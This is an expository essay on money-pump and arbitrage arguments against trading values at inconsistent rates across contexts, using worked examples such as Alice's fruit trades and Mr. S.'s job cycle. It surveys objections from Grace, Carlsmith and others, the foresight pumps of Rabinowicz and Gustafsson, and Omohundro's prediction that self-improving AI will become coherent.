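# Arbitrage arguments against trading values at different rates in different contexts

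## What it means to trade one value for another at different rates

In decision theory, an arbitrage argument tries to show that an agent who trades the things it values at inconsistent rates will accept a series of deals that leaves it with less than it had. The agent may be a person, a firm, a hospital or a computer program. An agent that values both money and free time, for example, sometimes has to give up some of one to get more of the other. If it pays a high price for free time in one situation and sells free time at a low price in another, someone who can deal with it in both can buy at the low price, sell back at the high one and keep the difference. Economists have long reasoned this way about markets. Philosophers apply the same reasoning to a single agent, and many conclude that an agent open to such a loss is irrational.

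### Basic terms

An agent's *exchange rate* between two things is how much of one it will give up for one unit of the other. A commuter who will pay a toll of up to $6 to save 20 minutes has an exchange rate of $18 per hour.

A *context* is any feature of the situation that changes this rate, other than how much of each thing the agent already holds. The economist Robert Frank has an example, which Livingston (2016) quotes: people will often drive across town to save $10 on a $20 clock radio, but not to save $10 on a $1,000 television. The drive is the same and so is the saving. Only the price of the purchase differs, and that price is the context. (Livingston wonders whether anyone has data on crosstown drives, and traces the remark to a questionnaire about driving 20 minutes for a cheaper calculator.)

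*Arbitrage* is a set of trades at differing rates that gives one party a certain gain. For example, a traveller who buys euros at one kiosk for $1.05 each and sells them next door for $1.10 gains five cents per euro. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes arbitrage as a risk-free profit, such as one available when the same thing has different prices in two markets. The two kiosks share the loss in the traveller's case, but the arguments in this report concern a single agent who trades at both rates and so bears the whole loss.

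A *money pump* is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent where it started but with less of something it wants. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for the website Arbital, gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner, about to receive a mushroom slice, pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge, ending up with the original slice and one penny less.

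A course of action is *dominated* if the agent could take another that is better on at least one thing the agent values and worse on none. Paying full price while holding a valid coupon is dominated by using the coupon. The diner's three swaps are dominated by keeping the first slice and the penny.

The *adversary* is whoever offers the trades and gains from them. The adversary need not be cunning, since, as Hájek remarks, a fool or a kindly benefactor could offer the same losing set of deals by accident. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes it a condition of such arguments that the adversary needs to know no more than the agent does. Without that condition, the loss would prove little. If someone sells a painting cheaply because only the buyer knows who painted it, we can't infer from the sale whether the seller's values are consistent.

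### Rates that vary with holdings

Most exchange rates move around, usually for an innocent reason: the more of a thing one has, the less one more of it tends to matter. Suppose an agent has *a* apples and *o* oranges and ranks its possible holdings by the utility function

U = ln(*a*) + ln(*o*).

An agent with *a* apples and *o* oranges gains utility at the rate 1/*a* from a small extra amount of apple and 1/*o* from a small extra amount of orange. It will therefore give *a*/*o* apples per orange, the second rate divided by the first. With 8 apples and 2 oranges, it gives 4 apples per orange, and with 4 of each, it gives 1.

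These are marginal rates, which apply to trades of thin slices of fruit. The agent with 8 apples and 2 oranges would give up at most 2⅔ apples for a whole orange, not 4, because each slice of orange it gains makes the next slice worth less to it.

An adversary cannot exploit the fourfold difference in rates. Since ln(*a*) + ln(*o*) equals ln(*a* × *o*), the agent accepts a trade exactly when the trade raises the product of its apples and oranges. That product starts at 8 × 2 = 16. Suppose the adversary offers 2 oranges for 3 apples. The agent accepts, since 5 × 4 = 20. To come out ahead, the adversary must now take back the 2 oranges and leave the agent with fewer than the original 8 apples. But the agent now accepts only holdings whose product is above 20, and with 2 oranges that means more than 10 apples. The adversary would therefore have to give more than 5 apples to recover the oranges,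 after receiving only 3 for them.

Every trade the agent accepts raises the product. Any holding with less of one fruit and no more of the other has a lower product than the holding the agent started with, so no chain of accepted trades can end there. The same is true of any agent that ranks its holdings by one fixed score that rises with each good, whether or not the score uses logarithms.

That protection matters to the argument. As Hájek points out in discussing bets, showing that everyone who breaks a rule risks a sure loss gives nobody a reason to follow the rule, unless following it helps them avoid that loss. The example of the fruit agent shows that consistency does help, and that it leaves plenty of room for rates to change.

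### Rates that change while holdings stay the same

The arbitrage argument targets a rate that changes when the agent's holdings do not. The best-known evidence that people have such rates comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the first programme. A second group of 155 read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome.

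The students were trading guaranteed survivors against a chance of more, and the wording alone changed the terms they would accept. Each student answered only one version, so the figures don't show anyone contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of such students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

We can defend an agent whose rates shift like this by saying that the two contexts contain different goods. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) similarly suggest in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* that if a person's valuation of something changes over time, we may count the thing at the earlier time and the thing at the later time as two alternatives, which removes the apparent inconsistency. Sometimes this is plainly right, as when someone gives up more for hot soup in January than in July.

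But if any difference in circumstances can make two goods count as different, every pattern of choice can be excused, because no two choices occur in exactly the same circumstances. To limit this, Gustafsson (2022) proposes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that two outcomes should be treated as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This settles the disease case, where saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying. It helps less in other cases, because people disagree about which differences a rational agent may care about. Still, it makes clear that anyone who calls two rates inconsistent must first explain why the goods are the same.

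### Many values and consistent rates

Consistency of this sort requires only that an agent's relative values fit together. The agent may care about apples, plums, friendship and sleep in any proportions, and does not have to reduce them to one master value. For example, if an orange is worth 2 apples to it and a plum is worth half an apple, then an orange must be worth 4 plums.

"Utility" doesn't have to exist as something separate from the fruit. One could state every price in apples or, to borrow an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, in units of the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds. Doubling all the numbers wouldn't change any choice. The requirement also doesn't determine which values to have. Three pizza toppings have six possible strict rankings, and a diner with any of them would never pay to end up with the slice they started with.

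Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, shows how to check this requirement with a spreadsheet. Applied to goods, the method records each trade the agent accepts as a row of numbers, positive for what the agent gains and negative for what it gives up. The first step is to search for a set of relative values, none of them negative, under which no accepted trade counts as a loss. The second is to search for an arbitrage, which is a combination of the accepted trades, each taken in any multiple, that adds up to a certain loss. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that exactly one of these searches succeeds.

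The second search assumes that the agent will take its accepted trades together and at any scale. For the fruit agent, this assumption is reasonable only for small trades around one set of holdings. If we pool the 4-for-1 rate it accepts when it holds 8 apples and 2 oranges with the 1-for-1 rate it accepts when it holds 4 of each, the search will find an arbitrage that no adversary could carry out.

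### The argument in outline

With the terms in place, the argument has four steps.

1. The agent's exchange rate between two things differs from one context to another, while its holdings stay the same.
2. The contexts are linked: goods, money or a shared budget can move between them, so that a trade in one can be undone in the other.
3. An adversary chains the contexts together, buying from the agent where it sells cheaply and selling back to it where it pays dearly.
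4. The agent ends with less of something it values and no more of anything else, though it could have kept what it had by refusing every trade.

Suppose avoiding a drive across town is worth $8 to Frank's shopper on the day of the radio and $12 on the day of the television. On the first day, a neighbour with errands across town pays the shopper $9 to run one of them. On the second day, the neighbour charges $11 to run an equally long errand for the shopper. The shopper happily accepts both deals and ends up driving as much as without them, but with $2 less.

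Without the neighbour or any other market in errands, a shopper who drives for the radio but stays at home for the television is just as inconsistent as before. But driving for the television instead would have taken the same time and saved the same $10. Making both trips would have saved more money but used more time, and making neither would have saved less money but used less time. No available option dominates what the shopper did. The first step of the argument therefore holds, but the second fails, so there is no certain loss.

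The third step also relies on the unstated assumption that the shopper considers the neighbour's two offers separately. A shopper who saw them side by side would reject the pair. Rabinowicz observes that this kind of exploitation works only on agents who decide on each offer separately when they could have considered the whole package.

The fourth step can be read literally, as a warning about losing money, in which case it matters how likely the agent is to meet an adversary. Hájek compares the agent to a traveller who risks a painful death in Venice by going there. The bare possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. Gustafsson instead treats the loss as a symptom of a fault in the structure of the agent's preferences. The fault is there whether or not anybody ever exploits it, so it is enough that in some possible situation the agent would knowingly pay for what it could have kept for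 free. An agent in separated contexts therefore has nothing to worry about on the literal reading, but its preferences might still be at fault on Gustafsson's.

### Early history

The argument began with betting. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that a cunning bettor could make a set of bets, or "book", against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, so that this person would lose whatever happened. Hájek finds the term "Dutch book" for such a set of bets in a 1955 paper by R. Sherman Lehman.

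Rabinowicz gives the example of someone who assigns probability ½ to A and ½ to B, two events that cannot both happen, but only ¾ to "A or B". This person will pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens, and $50 for a similar ticket on B. The same person will sell, for $75, a ticket worth $100 if either happens. The payouts always cancel, so the person loses $25. The bettor values the same prospect at $100 when it is split into two tickets and at $75 when it is a single ticket, so the context here is how the prospect is packaged.

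The money pump also appeared in 1955. Davidson and colleagues, crediting Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, imagined a Mr. S. with a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because one step of rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 matters more to him than two steps of rank. So he gives up $500 for a step of rank when he considers the steps singly, but refuses the same price per step when he considers two at once. This can't be explained by how much rank and salary he already has, because no score based on rank and salary can put the first job above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. A department head could charge him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to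 move from associate to full, and then offer, for a further payment, to make him an assistant again.

The three philosophers may not have seen this as a proof from exploitation. Gustafsson thinks they may have meant only that Mr. S. would regret whichever job he took. The term "money pump" came a decade later, in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

Writers on artificial intelligence took up the argument because it seemed to offer a way to predict the behavior of systems not yet built. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro called a system exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A system able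 to inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove those that took few enough resources to repair. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics.

This prediction has drawn serious objections. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the standard theorems show only that agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems do not mention dominated strategies or exploitation, so a separate argument is needed for the conclusion Omohundro drew from the expected utility theorem, that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute, rejects all three steps in the reasoning: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we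 could predict the behaviour of an agent that did so.

Omohundro's own reasoning supports his prediction only where different rates cause losses, either to rivals or through wasted effort. If no trade connects two contexts and no resource is wasted between them, different rates cause no such loss, and a self-improving system would have no reason of this kind to make them match.

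## How two exchange rates produce a certain loss in Alice's fruit trades

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a simple case in which trades do connect an agent's different rates. In it, a woman named Alice trades fruit.

### The three trades

Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, which leaves her with no apples and 3 oranges. Then she trades 1 orange for 2 apples, which leaves her with 2 of each. Finally, she trades another orange for 3 apples and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges.

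Alice bought two oranges at 4 apples each, then sold one for 2 apples and one for 3. She ended up with the same number of oranges as before and (4 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 3 fewer apples. No single value for an orange makes all these trades worthwhile, because an orange must be worth at least 4 apples to her to justify buying it for 4, and at most 2 to justify selling it for 2.

The change in Alice's holdings does not excuse her change in rate. The rate of the agent with utility ln(*a*) + ln(*o*) also changed with its holdings, but no chain of trades that such an agent accepts can leave it with fewer apples and the same number of oranges. The logarithmic agent would have refused the first offer, which reduces the product of its apples and oranges from 8 to 0.

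Suppose Alice buys oranges at a market, where a fine display makes them seem worth 4 apples, and sells them at home, where they seem worth 2 or 3. The essay doesn't explain why her rate changes, and it doesn't mention an adversary. Three strangers who have never met could make the trades and end up with Alice's 3 apples between them. Nobody even has to gain from a loss like this. A footnote to the essay's pizza example suggests that the diner's lost penny could stand for the time spent moving slices around, which nobody else gains.

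The third trade is needed to make Alice's loss certain. If she had stopped after the second, she would have held 2 apples and 2 oranges, having already bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold one for 2. Her other choices were to refuse both trades (8 apples and 1 orange), to make only the first (0 and 3) or to make only the second (10 and 0). None of these gives her at least 2 of each fruit, so none dominates what she did. She would have done better to buy one orange for 4 apples and keep it, which would have left her with 4 apples and 2 oranges, but nobody offered her a single orange.

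The essay's general claim is therefore a little too strong. The claim is that if no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, some other strategy would have left her with more fruit of every kind. That follows only if she can split the trades into smaller ones, or if further trades are available to complete the cycle. The essay's hospital example includes a similar qualification, because some options there are too large for the budget.

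### Any two rates

Suppose Alice will give *r*₁ apples for an orange in one context and will sell an orange for *r*₂ apples in another, with *r*₁ greater than *r*₂. Each round, in which she buys one orange and sells one, leaves her with the same number of oranges and *r*₁ − *r*₂ fewer apples, so she loses *n*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) apples over *n* rounds. In the original story, *r*₁ is 4 and *r*₂ averages 2½, so she loses 2 × 1½ = 3 apples over two rounds.

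If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are Alice's exact limits, she is indifferent to each trade and might not make it. The adversary can improve both offers slightly so that she strictly prefers each trade to no trade. For example, if her limits are 4 and 2, the adversary can sell her an orange for 3¾ apples and buy it back for 2¼, and she still loses 1½ apples per round.

Alice is open to a certain loss because she will buy oranges where she values them at 4 apples and sell them where she values them at 2. If she bought only where she values them at 2 and sold only where she values them at 4, her two rates would be just as inconsistent, but she would gain 2 apples each round.

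### Closed chains of trades

With three or more goods, an agent's exchange rates can be inconsistent even if the agent has only one rate for each pair. Suppose Alice will trade 1 orange for 2 apples, 1 apple for 3 plums, and 1 orange for 5 plums, in either direction. An adversary with 5 plums can trade them to her for an orange, then the orange for 2 apples, then the apples for 6 plums. The adversary now has one more plum than before, and Alice has her orange and apples back but one fewer plum.

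An orange is worth 5 plums to Alice when she compares the two directly, but 6 when she values the orange in apples first. Her rate depends on context, here the fruit with which she compares the orange, and the inconsistency is not visible in any single pair of fruits.

A *closed chain* is a series of trades that ends with the good it started from. To see whether one is profitable, we write each rate as the number of units the adversary receives for each unit handed over, and multiply. Here the adversary gets ⅕ of an orange per plum, 2 apples per orange and 3 plums per apple, and

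⅕ × 2 × 3 = 6/5.

So an adversary gets back 1.2 plums for each plum they put in. Alice is safe only if the product is exactly 1, because if it is below 1, an adversary can make the same trades in reverse, which turns the product into its reciprocal. Alice's original trades form the shortest closed chain, from apples to oranges and back. The people she dealt with paid 5 apples for two oranges and received 8 apples for two, so the product was 8/5.

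According to a footnote in the essay, nothing in it would count as a proof to a mathematician. But for fixed rates that work in both directions, the missing proof is short. A price list gives each good a single number, so that the rate between any two goods is the ratio of their numbers. One price list fits all the rates if and only if the rates around every closed chain of trades multiply to 1. *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization* (Ellerman, 1990) traces this result to Augustin Cournot's work of 1838 and to Gustav Kirchhoff's 1847 law about voltages around a circuit.

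Suppose first that there is such a list, with prices *p* for each fruit. The rates around the chain from oranges to apples to plums and back to oranges multiply to

(*p*ₒᵣₐₙ₉ₑ / *p*ₐₚₚₗₑ) × (*p*ₐₚₚₗₑ / *p*ₚₗᵤₘ) × (*p*ₚₗᵤₘ / *p*ₒᵣₐₙ₉ₑ) = 1,

because each price appears once above the line and once below it. The same cancellation happens in a chain of any length.

Suppose instead that every closed chain multiplies to 1. We set the price of an apple at 1. To price any other fruit, we pick a chain of trades that turns it into apples and multiply the rates along the way. Every such chain gives the same price, because going to apples by one chain and coming back by another makes a closed chain, whose product is 1. These prices also match the direct rates. We can turn an orange into apples by trading it for plums and the plums for apples, so the price of an orange equals the number of plums it fetches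 times the price of a plum.

This procedure fails with Alice's three rates because a plum is worth ⅓ of an apple if she trades it directly, but ⅖ if she trades through oranges. Changing any one of the rates would make them consistent: an orange could be worth 6 plums, or an apple 2½ plums, or an orange 1⅔ apples. The theorem doesn't determine which rate she should change.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a consistent set of prices, with an orange worth 2 apples, a plum 0.5 and a strawberry 0.1. At these prices, Alice would give 4 strawberries for a plum (0.4 apples for 0.5) but not 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple (4 apples for 3). The three prices determine the exchange rates for all six pairs of fruits. *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network* (2014) shows that, in general, *n* goods have only *n* − 1 independent exchange rates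 when arbitrage is impossible.

If every pair of goods trades directly, we only need to check chains of three goods for inconsistency. For example, a chain through apples, oranges, plums and strawberries splits into two chains of three if we add a trade from plums to apples and its reverse, which cancel. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* (2019) applies this fact to currencies. It starts from the midpoints between buying and selling prices in a real market, which aren't always consistent, and calculates nearby rates that are. One set is 0.671169 euros per Canadian dollar, 130.845 yen per euro and 0.0113871 Canadian dollars per yen, which multiply to 1, apart from rounding.

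Kováčová, Menz and Patel (2025), in *Non-conservative optimal transport*, prove a version of the theorem that also covers markets with spreads, where the product of the rates around a closed chain can be less than 1 but not more. They turn each rate into a distance by taking the negative of its logarithm, so multiplying rates along a chain becomes adding distances along a route. A profitable closed chain becomes a loop of negative length, and repeating it would shorten any route without limit. If there is no such loop, each good has a shortest distance from a chosen starting good, and these distances determine the prices. Standard route-finding software can therefore search for a money pump.

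### What the argument assumes

The theorem is only about exchange rates, so showing that inconsistent rates make Alice lose apples also requires several facts about her and her situation. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which may be false. Alice's case needs at least these five.

1. *She trades in both directions at her stated rate.* Most traders ask more for a thing than they would pay for it, and a wide enough spread can absorb the difference between two contexts. Yudkowsky's essay grants that offering to buy and sell bets at the same price is unwise in real life, since someone better informed can choose which side to take.
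2. *Goods keep their identity across contexts.* An orange bought as a cold remedy may not be the same good as one sold as a snack. It also has to survive the journey, since she can't resell an orange that has rotted.
3. *The adversary meets her in both contexts.* Several people can share the role, but somebody must sell to her at the market and somebody must buy from her at home.
4. *She wants more of each good.* The essay says that Alice does worse "if apples have any positive value to her at all". If she can use only 5 apples before the rest spoil, and can't sell or give away the others, losing 3 of her 8 costs her nothing.
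5. *She does not change her rates.* An Alice who counted her apples after the first round might refuse a second, and one who saw the whole series coming might refuse the first.

Dropping different assumptions has different effects. If oranges at the market and oranges at home are different goods to Alice, her rates were never inconsistent. If nobody ever visits her at home to buy oranges, her rates are still inconsistent but she avoids the loss, as Frank's shopper did without the neighbour.

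The size of the trades matters too. Kováčová and colleagues assume that there are no separate fees, that any quantity is available and that trading doesn't move the rates. A fee of one apple per trade would leave Alice even worse off, but it might also make the trades unprofitable for the adversary. Selling an orange for 4 apples and buying it back for 2½ brings in 1½ apples, which is less than the 2 apples in fees.

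### Grace's objection

Suppose all the assumptions hold and Alice ends up with 5 apples instead of 8. In the post *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, asks why an agent like Alice should regard this as a loss. Her example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2.

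Say this agent has four apples. It sells them for $1 each, then uses the $4 to buy apples at $2 each, and ends with two. It was indifferent to each trade, so it seems at least implicitly indifferent between four apples and two. The reasoning also works in reverse, since the agent could sell two apples for $2 each and use the $4 to buy four at $1 each.

Grace draws the two rates as two sets of lines on a graph of apples against dollars. The agent is indifferent between all the points on any one line. Because the two sets cross, it can get from any point to any other by switching between them. So four apples are equivalent to being a dollar in debt, and also to winning the lottery. Other goods also get inconsistent values. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples.

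By the agent's own standards, nothing bad has happened, because losing a dollar is equivalent to a series of exchanges it was happy to make. The loss therefore gives it no more reason to reform than the exchanges did. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. If any evaluation is as good as any other, the agent could just as well decide to become less coherent.

Grace doesn't think people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to believe they are indifferent between everything, and they seem to become more coherent over time. She complains that the usual argument doesn't explain why.

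The algebra of prices gives the objection some support. If an apple is worth 3 plums and an orange is worth 2 apples, then an orange is worth 6 plums. If an orange is also worth 5 plums, the price *p* of a plum must satisfy 6*p* = 5*p*, so *p* is zero, and the other fruits, including Alice's 3 apples, are worth nothing either. Ellerman points out that whenever rates in a connected market fail the closed-chain test, the only prices that fit them are all zero, because at those rates a trader could get any amount of anything for nothing.

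### Whether the loss counts as a loss

The obvious reply is that Alice wants apples whichever rate she uses. The table below shows the value of her fruit in apples after each trade, first counting an orange as 4 apples and then as 2.

| | Apples | Oranges | Value if an orange is worth 4 | Value if an orange is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| After the first trade | 0 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
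| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Alice ends up 3 apples worse off at either rate, or at any other, because she starts and ends with one orange, so its value doesn't affect the comparison. Both sales were mistakes if an orange is worth 4 apples, and the purchase was a mistake if it is worth 2. The series looks harmless only to someone who changes the rate between trades.

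I think this reply finds the weak step in the objection, which is the word "implicitly".

Grace's agent takes four apples when offered a direct choice between four and two. It counts as indifferent between them only if its indifference carries over from each comparison to the next, and there is no reason to expect that when its exchange rates are inconsistent. The adversary doesn't need the indifference to carry over, because the apples actually change hands at each step, whatever the agent concludes about their value.

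A reader's comment on Grace's post makes a similar point with an imagined prize of plates. The winner prefers 5 lovely plates plus 10 ugly ones to the 5 lovely plates alone, because the larger set contains more. They prefer 5 plates of middling quality to the larger set, because the average quality is higher, and prefer the 5 lovely plates to the middling ones for the same reason. At a charge of 25 cents a switch, three switches return the winner to the 5 lovely plates with 75 cents less. The commenter expects the winner to notice that they had the same plates and more money three switches ago, unless they find the switching fun.

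The reply also rules out the all-zero price list. That list is consistent with Alice's rates, but not with her wanting more apples both at the market and at home.

A result about consumers extends the reply beyond a single pair of rates. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, describe a consumer who buys 1 unit of one good and 2 of another when they cost $1 and $2, then 2 units of the first and 1 of the second when the prices are reversed. Each basket costs $5 but would have cost $4 on the other occasion. An arbitrageur who buys each basket when it is cheap and sells it to the consumer when it is expensive makes $2. The paper proves that the most an arbitrageur can make in this way equals the least the consumer can have overpaid, across all utility functions of a standard shape in which more is always better. So the consumer overpaid by at least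 $2, whichever of these utility functions they have. The calculation assumes that a basket is worth the same on both occasions.

Grace also suggests that even a tiny incoherence makes a large class of things equivalent, but the smaller the inconsistency, the more trades it takes to connect two holdings that are far apart. If the agent's two prices for an apple are $1.00 and $1.01, it takes 100 rounds to lose a dollar. Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, finds a similar relationship for judgments of probability. If an arbitrageur with capped stakes can gain only a little, the judgments are close to ones that fit the standard model.

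A harder question is whether avoiding the loss is worth what the agent must give up. Joe Carlsmith raises it in a 2023 essay on why people who don't believe in objective moral truths should bother to make their values systematic. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dollar in total to trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. It could have kept the dollar by staying with A, but then it would have turned down C, which it prefers to A. Stopping at C or B would also have meant turning down something it prefers. If it cares more about each of these preferences than about a dollar, becoming consistent means giving up something it values more than the dollar it saves.

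Carlsmith considers the answer that each preference is a wish for more of something, so a consistent agent could satisfy all of them better. Carlsmith thinks this reads too much into the preferences, since someone may prefer A to B without wanting as much A as possible. Alice's wishes do have the required form, because the example stipulates that she wants more of each fruit, and refusing the trades would leave her with more fruit. The reply to Grace is therefore convincing in Alice's case. It is weaker where A, B and C are careers or moral principles, which don't come in amounts, and where trading in a circle loses only a little money.

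Recognising a loss doesn't guarantee that an agent will change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists the other conditions. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make this a priority. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, and not conclude that losing money is good because each exchange along the way was good.

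The same page partly answers Grace's question about the direction of reform with the example of a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls each. The creature is more likely to settle on exactly 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin, although either change could make it coherent. Alice could make a similarly small change by valuing an orange at 3 apples both at the market and at home. She would then refuse to buy two oranges for 8 apples, refuse to sell one for 2, and be indifferent to selling one for 3.

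## Whether foresight protects an agent from a chain of bad trades

Alice could also keep both her rates and look ahead. If she knows that any orange she buys at the market for 4 apples she will later sell at home for 2, she can decline to buy it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how much protection this foresight gives, often using the example of Mr. S. and his three jobs.

In Gustafsson's version, a professor with the same preferences as Mr. S. starts with a contract for the full professorship. A dean charges $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

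The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees "which way the wind is blowing" can stop the pump by rejecting an offer (quoted in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*). Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a different policy, *resolute choice*, in which the agent settles on a plan in advance and keeps to it. A resolute professor could decide before the meeting to leave with the full professorship, and then turn down whatever the dean offers.

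Defenders of the money-pump argument have to show that it works against an agent who knows which trades are coming, since a loss to a better-informed adversary would prove little. Gustafsson accepts that the professor must know the whole set-up in advance.

### Reasoning backwards from the last offer

An agent with this knowledge can use *backward induction*. It works out what it would do at the last offer, takes that as given when it considers the previous offer, and continues back to the present. Suppose the professor cares more about each preference between jobs than about $60.

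1. At the last offer, the professor would pay $20 to go from associate to full professor.
2. Accepting the associate professorship would therefore lead to the full professorship with $60 less. The professor would rather be an assistant professor with $20 less, and so would refuse.
3. Accepting the assistant professorship would therefore mean keeping it. The professor prefers it to the full professorship, even at a cost of $20, and so accepts.

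The professor pays once and leaves with a job they prefer to their old one. Their preferences are still cyclic, but the dean has had to give them something for the $20. McClennen thought that this kind of foresight defeats the money pump, and Rabinowicz agreed in a 1995 paper.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

In 1997, Rabinowicz found a way to make the money pump work against an agent with foresight. If the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter only has to make it again at the next stage.

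Suppose the dean and the professor will meet three times. At the last meeting the professor will accept whatever is on offer, since nothing comes after it. Refusing a trade at an earlier meeting therefore only means that the professor finishes one step earlier in the cycle. If they refuse once, they finish as an associate professor with $40 less, but they would rather be a full professor with $60 less, which is the result of never refusing. So they make all three trades, knowing how they will end up. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of options and rounds, as long as the payments never reverse the agent's preferences.

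This reasoning requires the professor to predict what a refusal would lead to, and so to assume that they would keep choosing rationally after it. But if the reasoning is right, refusing is itself irrational, and someone who has just made one mistake has some reason to expect another.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by having the agent pay at the start. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20 and leave the professor with the full professorship. If the professor declines, the dean will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate professorship for free. If the professor declines that too, the dean will offer the assistant professorship, also for free. Accepting any offer ends the meeting.

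The professor would accept the assistant professorship if it came to that. Knowing this, they would take the associate professorship when the dean offered it, because they prefer associate to assistant. At the start, therefore, the choice is between staying a full professor with $20 less and becoming an associate professor, and the professor pays the $20 to keep the job they already had.

Here the professor doesn't have to predict what they would do after a mistake. Suppose declining to pay were rational. The professor would then have no reason to distrust their judgment at the next offer, and they would take the associate professorship. But they prefer paying $20 and remaining a full professor to that outcome, so declining to pay was not rational.

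The payment can also be much larger. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers, each one cent apart, in which the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the start. This works only if the agent is always willing to pay one more cent for a preferred option, however much it has already cost, and that is hard to believe of a professor who earns $5,000.

### Paying to prevent an offer

Alice's two rates expose her to a similar loss. Suppose first that she starts with 8 apples and no oranges. A stallholder at the market will sell her an orange for 3¾ apples, and a visitor to her home will offer 2¼ apples for it. Since an orange is worth 4 apples to her at the market and 2 at home, each trade appeals to her where it takes place. But she can see that the two trades together would leave her with 6½ apples and no orange. She refuses to buy and keeps her 8 apples, so Schick's objection is correct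 about this simple chain.

Now suppose Alice sets out with 8 apples and 1 orange, and the visitor is coming in any case. At the market, she knows she will sell her orange that evening for 2¼ apples. At her market rate, that is a loss of 1¾ apples. The visitor is also at the market and offers to stay away for 1 apple.

| What Alice does | Apples | Oranges | Value if an orange is worth 4 | Value if an orange is worth 2 |
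|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the visitor to stay away | 7 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Doesn't pay, and sells the orange at home | 10¼ | 0 | 10¼ | 10¼ |
| Doesn't pay, and keeps the orange at home | 8 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

At the market, Alice would most like to keep both the apple and the orange. But she can't keep both by refusing to pay, because at home she will prefer 10¼ apples to 8 apples and an orange. So she pays, and ends up with one fewer apple than if she had turned down both of the visitor's proposals, while the visitor gains an apple and gives up nothing.

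Foresight doesn't reduce Alice's maximum loss. If she expects to sell an orange at home for *s* apples, she will pay up to *r*₁ − *s* to prevent the sale, where *r*₁ is her market rate. The visitor can set *s* just above her home rate, *r*₂, so the payment can come very close to *r*₁ − *r*₂. This is also the maximum loss for a short-sighted Alice in one round of buying and selling.

She may not refuse the stallholder even with foresight. Suppose she again has 8 apples and 1 orange, the visitor will buy exactly one orange whatever she does, and nobody offers to call off the visit. If she buys nothing at the market, she will end the day with 10¼ apples and no orange. If she buys an orange for 3¾ apples, she will end the day with 6½ apples and 1 orange, which she values at the market at 10½ apples. So she buys it, knowing she will finish with 1½ fewer apples than she has now and still one orange.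 Foresight stopped her in the earlier case only because the visitor would have had nothing to buy if she had refused the stallholder.

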